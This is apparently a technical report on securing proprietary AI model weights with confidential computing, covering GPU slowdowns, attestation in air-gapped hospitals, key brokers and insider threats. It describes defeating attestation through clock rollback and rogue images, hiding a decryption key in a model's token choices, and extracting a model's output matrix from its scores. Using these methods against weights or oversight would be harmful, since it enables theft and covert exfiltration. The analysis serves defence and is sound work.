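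A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Yin and Wang suggest that these models lose more speed because choosing the weights requires extra small transfers at every step. GPT-OSS-120B is also a mixture-of-experts model, but it lost little speed because requests arrived slowly and the server had spare time.

Asad and Grunseid's results depend heavily on the software. They ran SGLang, another common inference program, first in its standard form and then with patches that let the processor prepare the next step while it waits for a copy. The table's two single-GPU rows use different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the patches. But on a single GPU, the patches also cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as with confidential mode off. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential AI, and Yin and Wang work at Phala. Both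 companies sell confidential computing, so they have a commercial reason to show that the losses can be fixed.

The slowdown also depends on the length of the answers. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14 percent of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long and about 1 percent when they were 2,048. Reading a prompt sends a lot of encrypted traffic over NVLink, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. A hospital using its model to sort letters into categories would therefore lose more throughput than one using it to write discharge summaries.

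Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent in their tests, dividing the difference by the figure measured in confidential mode instead of the ordinary one. This is useful for a buyer because it gives the extra capacity needed to do the same work. A server that loses 17 percent of its throughput needs 21 percent more GPUs.

Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token, but their server was badly overloaded. Ten requests for Mistral-7B arrived every second, and the reported speeds imply that the server finished only about 1.5. Even with confidential mode off, the average wait was 280 seconds, most of which must have been spent in the queue. In a second test, with a fixed number of requests in progress, Mistral-7B's typical response time rose by 12 to 16 percent. They didn't trace where the extra time went, so it is unclear why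 their H100 lost so much more speed than the one in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

*Confidential LLM Inference* also compares the H100 with running the whole model inside a processor's TEE, without a GPU. With Llama2 7B, Intel TDX had an overhead of about 6 to 11 percent, similar to the GPU's. The confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token for small batches, and the same at a batch size of 128. Unlike the H100, the processor also encrypts its memory. But Llama2 70B did not fit in one processor's memory, and on two processors it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, the paper's limit for comfortable reading. The processor is therefore a realistic alternative only for small models.

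### NVIDIA's figure of 98 percent

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance on Blackwell, but only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length in its own table reached 98 percent. The average loss was about 4 percent.

NVIDIA tested under favourable conditions. It used SGLang with patches for confidential mode, while Yin and Wang's losses of up to 28 percent on the same type of GPU came from vLLM with its default settings. NVIDIA measured steady generation of 1,024-token answers and excluded loading. It says it measured the wait for the first token, but its results table omits that figure. It also appears not to have enabled an SGLang option that speeds up communication between GPUs, so an ordinary server tuned for speed might have been faster than its baseline.

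Even so, the figure is plausible for a large model on patched software, since Asad and Grunseid got similar results on B200s. Faster hardware alone won't remove the slowdown. Yin and Wang found that one vLLM workload lost about 10 percent on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26 percent on the much faster B300, because the arithmetic took less time but the delays did not shrink with it.

### Operating restrictions

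NVIDIA also advertises that companies can move any model into a protected environment with no code changes, but in its FAQ it promises this only for "many supported workloads". The operations guide lists CUDA functions that return an error in confidential mode. One prepares existing CPU memory for fast access by the GPU, and a group of others handles multicast, which sends data from one GPU to several others at once. Asad and Grunseid had to change SGLang to add results together without multicast.

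Two NVIDIA features for sharing a GPU are also unavailable. Multi-Instance GPU divides one GPU into several smaller ones, and Multi-Process Service lets several programs run efficiently on one GPU at the same time. Without Multi-Instance GPU, a confidential VM takes up a whole GPU even if its model would fit in a small part of one.

CUDA normally tolerates some mismatch between the version a program was built for and the version the driver supports, but NVIDIA doesn't support such a mismatch in confidential mode. The inference software and the driver are both in the guest image, so the provider may have to update them together and then approve the new image's measurement.

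Because of a flaw in older versions of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines, the host server needs twice as much memory as it can give to confidential VMs. Ubuntu 25.10 is the first Ubuntu release to include the fix. NVIDIA also recommends version 3.5.0 or later of the OpenSSL encryption library, which encrypts faster on recent processors.

Yin and Wang found that a VM on a B300 server had to have one, two, four or eight GPUs, and they ran two-GPU VMs with NVLink encryption on. Fabric Manager, which is software on the host, sets up the NVLink switches for each group of GPUs. The VM can check its GPUs, but attestation doesn't yet cover Fabric Manager or the switches' routing tables, so the provider has to trust the host operator with the routing.

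### Models in customers' buildings

Google has brought its Gemini models to Google Distributed Cloud, which runs in customers' own facilities. In April 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview on Blackwell GPUs and promised that infrastructure operators could not see prompts or fine-tuning data, but it did not mention the weights. In a May announcement about Gemini 3.0 on Dell's PowerEdge XE9780 servers, also in preview, NVIDIA presented confidential computing as a way to run such models without exposing the developer's intellectual property. The setup therefore seems intended to protect both the weights and the customer's data.

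Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash. Flash is Google's name for its smaller, faster models, so this preview doesn't show that Google would be willing to put its most valuable weights on a customer's premises. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* lists a secure BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) and attestation among the protections. To check what the system runs, outsiders would need the source code and the approved measurements as well as attestation, and NVIDIA's April announcement offers neither the code nor the measurements.

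The AI developer SpaceXAI is the clearest example of a company using the technology to protect its weights. In May, NVIDIA said that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to the Dell AI Factory, Dell's range of on-site AI systems, with protection for both the weights and the customer's data. NVIDIA's product page now describes this in the present tense but lists no launch date or customer, so it is unclear whether the service is in production. The page also doesn't explain how an outsider could check the protection. Dell sells the underlying product as Confidential Compute for Dell AI Factory with NVIDIA.

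NVIDIA's page also lists the speech-model company Deepgram and the security company Fortanix, which together keep Deepgram's weights and customers' audio encrypted on customers' premises. This is close to the hospital's situation, since the intended customers are in regulated industries, but NVIDIA again doesn't give the service's status or a way to check it.

### Models in other companies' clouds

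Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, has the best-documented service. Its Model Vault gives each customer a separate copy of a Cohere model. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that an encrypted version went live on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. This version runs in confidential VMs on AMD or Intel processors, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

Cohere sells this as protection for the customer's data, including from Cohere. The same hardware should also stop a cloud company's staff from reading Cohere's weights, but Cohere doesn't advertise that. Cohere's customer guide, *Remote Attestation*, doesn't describe how the weights reach the VM or who holds their key.

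Customers can verify much of the system. On AMD servers, a program on the customer's side sends a nonce, checks the processor's evidence itself and uses NVIDIA's online service to check the GPU's. On Intel servers, Intel Trust Authority checks both. Cohere publishes signed policies containing the approved measurements. When the service launched, Kerner reported that Cohere planned to open its full serving software to independent auditors. Cohere's guide now describes the guest image and inference software as open source and reproducibly built, so an outsider can check them against the published measurements. A provider could publish the same material to reassure a hospital.

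Other developers may follow. NVIDIA says its GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some requests from Apple devices, but doesn't mention Apple's weights. In October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way for leading developers to use dedicated servers owned by cloud companies and other businesses. NVIDIA's product page doesn't name any developers that use it.

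Some of the most valuable model weights already run on other companies' machines, apparently without this protection. In the April announcement, NVIDIA reported that OpenAI was running large-scale inference, including for ChatGPT, on GB200 and GB300 racks in Google's cloud. The same announcement described a preview of confidential VMs with the RTX PRO 6000 as the first confidential computing service for Blackwell GPUs in any cloud. The racks OpenAI was using have different Blackwell GPUs, so OpenAI was probably relying then on its contract with Google and Google's internal controls to keep the weights from Google's staff.

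## Why is attestation hard in an air-gapped facility?

An air-gapped facility has no network link to the outside, so data can enter or leave only on media that people carry. Military and intelligence sites often work this way. Suppose the hospital group does the same with its model servers so that patient records can't leave over a network. The ordinary attestation protocol then stops working, because the verifier needs current information from several outside services and the key broker may also be outside.

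A complete air gap is much more restrictive than blocking most internet traffic. The network settings in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* deny general internet access but still let the servers contact the key broker and either NVIDIA's services or a local cache of their data. A completely air-gapped site needs a substitute for every service in this table.

| Outside service | What it supplies | Substitute inside the facility |
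|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's attestation service | A verdict on the GPU's evidence | A local verifier |
| NVIDIA's reference-value service | Approved measurements for each firmware and driver version | Signed files stored on site |
| NVIDIA's revocation service | Whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate | Stored replies, which may last only a day |
| Intel's certificate and registration services | A certificate for the processor, current firmware levels, revocation lists | Files carried in by hand, most of which expire after 30 days |
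| AMD's key distribution service | A certificate for the chip, AMD's certificate chain, a revocation list | Files carried in by hand |
| A time source | The current date | A clock that the host's staff can't change |
| The provider's key broker | The decryption key | A broker on site, or messages carried by hand |

### Files that people can carry in

Intel's certificates work fairly well at an isolated site. Intel doesn't allow production systems to query its certificate service every time they check evidence, so operators already keep a local cache, and an air-gapped site can fill that cache by hand. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, staff run a tool on the isolated server to collect the processors' identity data in a file. They then use a connected computer, which doesn't need TDX, to register the server with Intel.

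The server must be registered again if someone adds or replaces a processor, or if Intel fixes a flaw in certain parts of the firmware. A failed processor could therefore keep the model offline until someone makes the trip to register the server again. The verifier also needs Intel's list of current firmware levels, the identity of the Quoting Enclave and the revocation lists. These files expire 30 days after download.

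For AMD servers, *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, from the confidential-computing software vendor Anjuna, gives a similar procedure. Staff carry in a certificate for the individual chip and the certificates that link it to AMD's root key, and the server sends these with its evidence. The revocation list goes to the verifier instead. Anjuna's verifier rejects any list that isn't signed by AMD's root key, has passed its next-update date or is older than the list already stored.

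The verifier also stops using a revocation list after 24 hours by default, but an isolated site can turn off that limit and rely on AMD's expiry date alone. An administrator who controls the verifier could also use an emergency override at any time to suspend revocation checks completely.

NVIDIA's part of attestation is harder to move inside the facility. Its local verifier checks the GPU's evidence on site but, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, still calls the company's online services for reference values and revocation status. The reference values are easy to store locally because they are signed files, and NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* lists an option to read them from disk.

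NVIDIA says it normally hosts the verifier's signed files itself partly to keep them away from customer systems that an attacker may have compromised. A local copy loses that separation. An administrator can't alter a file without invalidating its signature, but they can still keep a newer file from reaching the verifier.

The revocation service answers each query with a signed reply, and the sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. According to *OCSP Client*, NVIDIA's toolkit won't cache a reply beyond that time. If all replies last that long, a site with monthly deliveries would have valid revocation data for its GPUs on at most one day in 30, and never if delivery took more than a day.

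A stored reply can't contain a fresh nonce either. According to an internet standard published by the RFC Editor, if a certificate's status changes before the last reply expires, someone can present a copy of that reply to make the certificate look valid. A nonce prevents this, but only NVIDIA can sign a reply containing a new one. The package description on Socket shows that NVIDIA's Python toolkit includes the nonce by default but has a setting to leave it out, which a verifier relying on stored replies would have to use.

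NVIDIA's Trust Outpost product stores reference values and revocation replies on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems, subject to an agreement with the company, but doesn't explain how the stored replies stay current without a connection. NVIDIA may give these customers replies that stay valid longer, the verifier may accept expired ones, or someone may have to bring in new data every day. The provider needs to find out which. Accepting expired replies would fail a test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, which requires attestation to fail before key release if any collateral is missing or out of date.

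### How long a revoked version stays in use

NVIDIA acknowledged the problem in July 2023, when it opened confidential mode to early users. In a white paper that month, Nertney promised a local option for "truly air-gapped scenarios" but warned that the local revocation data might be stale and that the verifier's integrity might be in doubt.

The delay is easy to calculate. If updates arrive every *T* days and NVIDIA revokes a firmware version *r* days after one of them, the site keeps accepting that version for another

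*T − r* days

If an air-gapped facility receives updates every 30 days and a revocation is issued two days after one, the revocation reaches the facility 28 days later. The average delay is 15 days if revocations are equally likely on any day. Weekly deliveries would cut the 28-day delay to five days and the average to three and a half.

These figures assume that the data is current when it arrives. Suppose staff need three days to download the files, scan them for malware and carry them in. Intel's files expire 30 days after download, so if deliveries came every 30 days, the old files would expire three days before their replacements arrived. A model that restarted in those three days couldn't attest. The site would have to schedule a delivery every 27 days, and even that would leave no allowance for a late courier.

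A dishonest administrator can lengthen the delay, because the hospital handles the updates. If the administrator throws away the weekly deliveries, the old files still work until they expire, and the five-day delay becomes 28 days again. Frequent deliveries therefore help only if the hospital's staff install them; otherwise, the provider has to rely on the files' expiry date.

An administrator who already has a working exploit for the revoked firmware needs only one start-up during the 28-day delay, because copying the weights takes only minutes. Shortening the delay helps more against someone who is still developing the exploit. A new revocation list affects only the next attestation, so a confidential VM that already has its key keeps running on the revoked firmware until it restarts, unless its own software checks again.

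### Who sets the clock?

An expiry date protects the weights only if the verifier has the right date. A verifier on the provider's premises uses the provider's clock, but one inside the hospital normally gets the time from the server or from a time server that the hospital's staff run.

Suppose the site's revocation data dates from 1 March and expires on 31 March. In May, an administrator sets the verifier's clock back to 20 March. The verifier then accepts the old data as valid, so it also accepts any firmware version that NVIDIA has revoked since 1 March.

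The verifier can resist this by recording the latest date in any signed file it has received and refusing to run with an earlier date. Anjuna's rule against older revocation lists provides similar protection. But an administrator can stop the recorded date from advancing by withholding newer files. If the verifier stores its records on an ordinary disk, the administrator can also restore the disk from a March backup, which erases everything recorded since.

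Some processors give a confidential VM a time counter that the hypervisor can't alter. The counter measures how long the VM has been running, so the VM can stop itself after 30 days, but it doesn't give the date and it restarts with each new VM. A satellite receiver gives the date, but whoever controls the antenna can feed it a false signal. The most practical option is probably a battery-powered clock inside a tamper-resistant device, which the provider sets before delivery. Such clocks drift by seconds or minutes a year, which hardly matters for files that are valid for a month.

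### A key service run by the people it should exclude

With no network link, the verifier and the key broker normally both have to be inside the facility, where the hospital's staff run them. Stale data would be manageable if the provider controlled both.

An administrator who controls the verifier can get the weights without attacking any hardware. They can modify the guest image so that it copies the decrypted weights to a shared disk, add the new image's measurement to the reference values, and start the image. The processor correctly reports the new measurement, the verifier matches it to a reference value, and the broker releases the key. The administrator can then remove the measurement from the reference values and delete the log entry.

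NVIDIA's reference design places the key service in the customer's building, even for connected sites, though NVIDIA says the design leaves the provider in exclusive control of its model. According to NVIDIA's threat model, the design doesn't protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. By default, the organisation that releases keys has no rights over the host or the VM, but NVIDIA doesn't require that organisation to be the provider. In a hospital, the key service and the servers might both belong to the same IT department.

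The provider also can't withdraw a key on its own. In NVIDIA's acceptance tests, disabling a model's key must make the model fail at its next start. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* likewise puts the retirement of old keys under the provider's control and includes an emergency stop for all releases. The provider can do these things from its own office when a site is connected, but at an air-gapped site it has to send a signed instruction and rely on the hospital's staff to install it. It also can't see how many times the broker has released the key.

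Another NVIDIA design avoids this by keeping the broker elsewhere. *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes how to run a proprietary model on a customer's untrusted server using FLARE, NVIDIA's open-source software for training across several organisations. The design assumes a remote key broker that everyone can trust, and it gives each customer a different key. The customer's server has to contact the broker whenever it starts, so the design doesn't work across an air gap as it stands.

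A provider could keep the broker outside the facility if people carried its messages. The hospital's staff would take the VM's evidence to the provider on a memory stick and bring back the data key, encrypted with the VM's public key. The VM would have to keep running in the meantime, because a restart destroys its private key, and the provider would have to accept a nonce that was hours or days old. This method lets the provider approve or refuse each key release and use up-to-date revocation data. But every restart takes the model out of service for the length of the trip, and a facility that forbids outgoing media couldn't use the method.

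### Protecting a key service on site

If the hospital can't accept such outages, the broker has to be on site, and the provider has to protect it from the people there. The traditional solution is a hardware security module (HSM). *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes a Fortanix system that keeps the provider's keys in a key manager validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. At that level, the device must erase its secrets when someone opens its covers. An administrator then can't get the wrapping key by reading memory or dismantling the box.

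The administrator may not need the wrapping key, though. If the verifier is an ordinary program next to the HSM, whoever controls that program can falsely report that the evidence passed, and the HSM will unwrap the data key. To prevent this, the HSM has to check the signed evidence itself and encrypt the data key with the public key in that evidence. Standard HSM commands don't include such a check, so the provider would need an HSM that can run custom code.

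The provider can also put the verifier and broker inside their own TEE, and Fortanix already sells a key manager that works this way. It runs in Intel SGX, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Fortanix's *DCAP Offline Attestation* (2026) explains how to attest it without a network link. Staff copy an identity file from each server to a connected computer, download the matching certificates and other files, and carry them back to that server.

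Fortanix's key manager attests when a customer creates a cluster (a group of servers that share the keys), adds or replaces a server, upgrades the software, or restarts after a BIOS change. It doesn't attest during normal operation, so a server that runs undisturbed for a year could rely on a year-old check. If the network fails at a connected site, the cluster automatically falls back to the stored files. The procedure covers only the key manager, so the model's servers and GPUs need separate checks.

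A TEE also doesn't protect the broker from people who are authorized to control it. If the hospital's staff hold the account that edits the release policy, they can approve their own image without bypassing any of the TEE's protections. To prevent this, the provider has to keep that account or build the policy into the measured program. Even then, an administrator could restore the broker's encrypted storage from an old backup, made when a flawed image was still on the approved list. The broker can detect this only if it can compare its storage with a counter that never decreases, which an HSM can supply.

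If the broker's TEE uses the same kind of processor as the TEE that runs the model, one flaw could expose both the wrapping key and the weights. Using processors from different makers, or keeping the wrapping key in an HSM, reduces that risk. But once the model is running, the administrator can attack its server directly, and protecting the key service doesn't prevent that.

### Requiring the provider's approval

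The provider can also make its own staff part of each release. The simplest method splits the wrapping key *W* into two parts. The provider generates a random string *A* as long as the key and computes

*B = W ⊕ A*

The provider's representative holds *A* and the hospital holds *B*. Neither part alone reveals anything about *W*, but *A ⊕ B* equals *W*. The two parts should be combined only inside the HSM or the broker's TEE, because anyone who saw *W* could keep it.

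Many key managers instead accept approval from a quorum, such as any three of five named people. If four of the five work for the hospital, three of them can approve a release without the provider, so the rule must also require the provider's approval.

Joint approval prevents an administrator from acting alone and gives the provider a witness to every release. But the representative could be bribed or threatened. They also need a reliable way to check what they are approving, because a screen connected to the hospital's server could show the approved image while a different one is running. They could verify the evidence on a provider-controlled laptop, if the facility allows one inside.

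Someone from the provider would have to be available whenever the model restarted, including at night. The hospital could require joint approval only for changes to the policy and let the broker handle restarts alone. This would keep the service running and still prevent staff from adding their own image, though the provider would no longer witness each release.

### Limiting a key to named chips and dates

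A release policy can list the individual chips that may receive the key. Each H100 has a unique embedded identifier and its own fused key, AMD issues a certificate for each chip, and Intel's certificates identify the server they belong to. Fortanix uses the same idea to let its software confirm that Fortanix made an appliance. It issues a signed file for each appliance's Intel identifier, and an offline customer downloads the file elsewhere and copies it to the server.

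With such a list, an administrator can't take the encrypted weights to a server they have prepared elsewhere, and an attestation key stolen from an unlisted chip can't be used to obtain the weights. But the list doesn't protect the listed chips while they are in the hospital's server room. It also slows repairs, because a replacement GPU can't receive the key until the provider has signed a new list and someone has carried it in.

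An expiring licence limits how long the provider can be without control. The provider signs a licence that lets the broker release the key until a set date, and sends a new one with each delivery. An administrator who discards the provider's instructions can then delay a withdrawal only until the current licence expires. The provider faces the same delay as with revocation data. If it decides to withdraw two days after signing a 30-day licence, the broker can still release the key for 28 days.

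A seven-day licence would reduce that to five days but need a delivery every week, and a late courier would prevent the model from restarting. A dishonest administrator could also use any grace period that the provider adds for late couriers.

The broker needs a trustworthy clock to enforce the licence. Without one, the licence could permit a fixed number of releases, such as ten, which requires only a counter that the administrator can't reset. But the hospital could still use one release and leave the VM running for a year, so the guest image needs its own limit, such as the renewal rule in the Weight Custody Manifest, enforced with the processor's protected time counter. None of these limits affects copies of the weights already made.

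### Logs that leave the building later

If the provider can't watch the key service, it can at least inspect the records afterwards. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists what the log should contain for each attestation and release:

- the identity of the VM, the version of its image and its measurement
- the policy version and the verifier's identity
- the decision, the time and the reason for any failure

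The log leaves out prompts, keys, customer data and confidential model names, so a security officer could review it before it left the facility.

In NVIDIA's design, these entries go to a security monitoring system, which the hospital would normally run, and an administrator could edit them there. The broker can make such edits detectable by including in each entry a hash of everything before it:

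*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)*

The broker then signs the latest hash with a key that never leaves its TEE or HSM. If an administrator deletes or changes an entry, every later hash is wrong. They could still remove the most recent entries, or restore the broker from a backup and have it write different entries from that point. Including a protected counter's value in each signed entry would let the provider detect both by comparing the log with the counter's current value.

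An administrator could also refuse to hand over the log. The provider can renew the licence only after it receives a complete log, so that if a release is hidden, the hospital loses its model within weeks. But the log arrives long after a thief could have copied the weights. It also records only what the broker did, so an administrator who read the weights directly from a running server would leave no trace in it.

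### Published deployments

There appears to be no published account of a proprietary model running in a fully disconnected facility with its GPU evidence checked on site. The closest is probably Jaiswal's report that an unnamed speech-model company is deploying its models inside customers' own environments with Fortanix's system. That system checks hardware through the remote attestation services of NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, so this isn't an example of offline attestation.

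Fortanix also advertises offline attestation for air-gapped AI systems, reasonably pointing out that an air gap blocks access from the internet but doesn't protect against administrators with root access or people with physical access to the machine.

Red Hat, which sells software for running confidential containers, lets customers run their own verifier and key broker. For GPUs, however, its *Chapter 1. Discover* describes using them with NVIDIA's remote service. An entry in Red Hat's development backlog requires a successful test in both connected and air-gapped setups, but nobody is assigned to it.

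A provider considering an air-gapped site would have to do much of the testing itself. It could run NVIDIA's acceptance tests with the network cable unplugged and a harmless file in place of the weights, let the collateral expire, and confirm that the broker refuses to release the key. It should then set the server's clock back a month and try again, a test that NVIDIA's list doesn't include.

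## Who can still reach the weights when the system works as designed?

Some people can still expose the weights even if the hospital's server has no exploitable bugs and nobody opens its case, because confidential computing puts a boundary around the running model and someone has to decide what runs inside it. The boundary's position depends on how the provider deploys the model.

### Three deployment modes

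The set-up described so far is the confidential VM, one of NVIDIA's three confidential computing modes. Its boundary surrounds a whole virtual machine and excludes the host's hypervisor and administrators. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one such system, built with Fortanix's key-management products. The host has no NVIDIA driver because the hypervisor passes the GPU directly to the VM. The guest image has remote login disabled, so even the provider's own staff have no ordinary way to log in while the model is running.

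The second mode, confidential containers, is for companies that use Kubernetes, a program that decides which server runs which container and restarts containers that fail. Kubernetes groups related containers into a pod. Pods normally share the host's operating system, so root can read their memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that this mode runs each pod in its own small confidential VM, using open-source software called Kata Containers.

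The hospital's Kubernetes administrators still send instructions to the pod. Kubernetes normally lets them open a command line inside a running container or change the program a container starts. An administrator who could do either in the model's pod would be inside the boundary and could read the weights without breaking any encryption. NVIDIA therefore says this mode's isolation is subject to "control-plane separation and enforced workload policy". This means software inside the pod has to refuse any instruction the provider hasn't approved.

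NVIDIA announced the third mode, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026. The tenant's operating system runs directly on a dedicated server, and the tenant controls all the software. The company that owns the server is outside the boundary, but NVIDIA says the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted". This suits an AI developer that rents servers from a cloud company, since only the developer's administrators have root access.

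If the hospital's staff administer the host software in this mode, the weights aren't protected from them. The staff have root access to the operating system that runs the model, so they can attach a debugger or read the model's memory, as on an ordinary server. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because an administrator can still be logged in to a genuine server running approved software.

The provider would have to administer the server inside the hospital's building. That protects the weights but exposes the patient records, because the provider's administrators would have root access to the machine that processes them. A confidential VM with no login avoids both problems, so it is the better choice for the hospital.

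| Mode | Boundary surrounds | Host administrators in the hospital | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM | One virtual machine | Outside | The guest image gives them no way in |
| Confidential containers | One pod | Outside | The pod refuses unapproved instructions |
| Confidential Bare Metal | The tenant's whole server | Inside, if they run the host software | The provider must run the host software |

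Providers running the largest models may have less choice of mode. Sina reports that the October announcement also extended support to Grace Blackwell racks with 72 GPUs and to eight-GPU Rubin systems, but doesn't specify which mode each system supports. Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault, and Google Cloud is extending support to its GB300 racks. A provider that needs a whole rack should find out whether bare metal is the only mode it supports before promising a hospital that neither side can read the other's data.

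### Who decides which machine gets the key?

NVIDIA describes all the parties to a confidential-VM deployment as outside the trust boundary of the environment where the model runs. None of them can read that environment's memory with normal tools. But some of them decide which software receives the decryption key, and that control can be as useful to a thief as reading the memory.

Whoever sets the reference values can approve a guest image that copies the weights to a shared disk. NVIDIA's *Personas* divides the work of running confidential containers into five jobs. One is the security engineer, who may handle reference values, policies and the release of secrets, and who "might or might not be" the Kubernetes administrator. A member of the hospital's staff who does both jobs can approve a modified image and then start it.

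The usual control is separation of duties, which means giving the two jobs to people who don't answer to each other. In NVIDIA's design with Fortanix, the model provider controls the key policy, and the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. Red Hat recommends running the verifier and key broker on a trusted cluster separate from the one that hosts the model. This helps the provider only if different people administer the two clusters.

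Routine maintenance can also weaken the reference values. When a guest image changes, NVIDIA asks for new measurements, an approved policy change and preserved "rollback values", so staff can return to the old image if the new one fails. The provider should archive the old values but remove them from the accepted list. Otherwise, a host administrator could later start an old image with a known flaw.

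The key service's administrator can reach the weights more directly, by editing the release policy to let an ordinary computer decrypt the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker could trick an honest administrator, take over their workstation or find a leaked access token.

Putting one person in charge of the reference values and another in charge of the key service doesn't stop either from causing the key to be released alone. The first could approve a bad image, and the second could drop the attestation requirement. Each change therefore needs a second approver, preferably at the provider. NVIDIA also calls for a negative test after any update to the verifier or key service, in which staff submit evidence that should fail and confirm that the service rejects it. This would catch a rule that someone had loosened by mistake.

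An outside company may run the key service too. By default, NVIDIA doesn't trust the supplier of the confidential-computing software with production keys unless that supplier explicitly operates the key-release service. In that case, the provider has to trust the supplier's staff as well.

### Who builds and signs the guest image?

Someone who builds the guest image could add a hidden login account. If the provider then measured and approved that image, it would pass attestation every time. A reproducible build is the best control, because a second team's build would not match the tampered image.

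The source code also needs protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who controls a developer's workstation can insert code as the developer writes. A reproducible build would include that code, so only a review of the source could find it. They also warn about malware in the saved machine templates that companies use to create build servers. If both teams start from the same infected template, their hashes will match, so comparing them won't reveal the malware.

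If the release policy accepts any image signed by the provider, one employee with access to the signing key could sign a malicious image and send it to an accomplice at the hospital. The provider can keep the signing key in an HSM that requires two people's approval, and list each accepted measurement in the policy so that a signature alone isn't enough.

The model provider and the hospital also need to agree on who has final authority over the guest image. NVIDIA makes the provider responsible for hardening the image, but its configuration template lists both the model provider and the VM platform's owner for the image and its administrative access. On the hospital's premises, that owner could be the hospital. The template also calls for an image with no root shell, and the provider should make sure that nobody at the hospital can add one for convenience.

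### What could the inference software leak?

The inference software has to read the weights, so anyone who writes part of it could add code that exports them. Many of these developers don't work for the provider. The image may include Python, PyTorch and other software written by outsiders. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the model needs.

The provider can also block every way out of the VM except the one for answers. A malicious program could still hide information in the answers. Whenever two words fit almost equally well, it could choose one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. If it hid one bit in every token, at 4,000 tokens per second, a trillion weights at four bits each would take

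*4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 4,000 bits per second = 10⁹ seconds*

or about 32 years. But the thief doesn't need the program to leak the weights. The encrypted file is already on the hospital's disks, and the data key that decrypts it is only 256 bits long. At one bit per token, the program could leak the key in 256 tokens, an answer of roughly 200 words that might look perfectly normal.

The inference program should therefore never have the key. A small, separately reviewed loader can decrypt the weights and erase the key before the inference program starts. But the inference program runs in the same VM, so it could request the key from the broker again. On an Intel server, the loader can prevent this by adding a value to one of the measurement registers after it receives the key. Software can't restore the old register value, so if the release policy checks that register, later requests from the VM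 will fail.

### What remains in the chip makers' hands?

The provider has to trust both the processor's maker and the GPU's maker, because either could expose the weights without the other's help. Someone with a surviving copy of the private key that NVIDIA fuses into a GPU could make another device pass as that GPU. A real confidential VM would then agree on session keys with the impostor device and send it the weights encrypted under those keys. Someone with a signing key from Intel or AMD could make an ordinary VM pass as a confidential one and receive the data key there.

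The provider can't audit these factories, so its main protection against a copied key is the maker's own manufacturing controls. It can protect itself better against malicious firmware by accepting only firmware whose hash matches a published one. If a chip maker signed a special version for one target, its hash would differ from that of the public release, and the provider would refuse it. This check can fail if the malicious code is in the part of the chip that takes the measurements.

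A chip maker could also become a threat without intending to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider attackers who alter a supplier's source code or tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre.

### What confidential computing never covered

**Copies outside the system.** The provider normally finishes training with an unencrypted copy of the weights on its own storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only inference, and they note that an insecure backup could defeat it. For the most dangerous models, they suggest either destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready or training inside a TEE as well. Few developers would want to destroy weights they still need for research, so the provider's offices may be an easier target for a thief than the hospital's server.

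**Logs.** Honest developers can also write inference software that leaks secrets. A developer might leave in a line that prints the program's settings, including the data key, when the program fails. Some systems save a crashed program's memory to a file, which could contain the weights themselves. Confidential computing doesn't inspect what the approved software writes. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* allows error types, request numbers and similar details in operating records, but no prompts, responses, keys or model data. The provider has to enforce that rule in the guest image, for example by turning off memory dumps and allowing only fixed log messages.

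**Queries.** Anyone allowed to use the model can learn about it from its answers. In the last step, a language model multiplies a list *h* of *d* internal numbers by a matrix *U* to get a score for each token in its vocabulary:

*s = Uh*

Suppose the service returns all the scores. An attacker sends more than *d* different prompts and places the lists of scores side by side as the columns of a matrix *S*, so that

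*S = UH*

where the columns of *H* are the internal lists. The vocabulary is usually much larger than *d*, but if the prompts are varied enough, *S* has exactly *d* independent columns. The attacker can count them to learn the model's internal width. They can also recover *U*, except for an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix *A*, because

*S = (UA)(A⁻¹H)*

fits the same scores for any *A* that has an inverse. With 16,000 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, *U* has 3.2 billion weights, about 0.3 percent of a trillion-weight model. The provider can prevent this calculation by building a guest image that returns only text.

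Someone who receives only text from a model can still train another model to imitate its answers. The imitation has different weights, but it may reproduce much of what made the original valuable. RAND's example of an output limit, 5 percent of the weights' size per year, would barely hinder this. For a one-terabyte model, it allows 50 gigabytes of text a year, a large training set of about 12.5 billion tokens at four bytes each.

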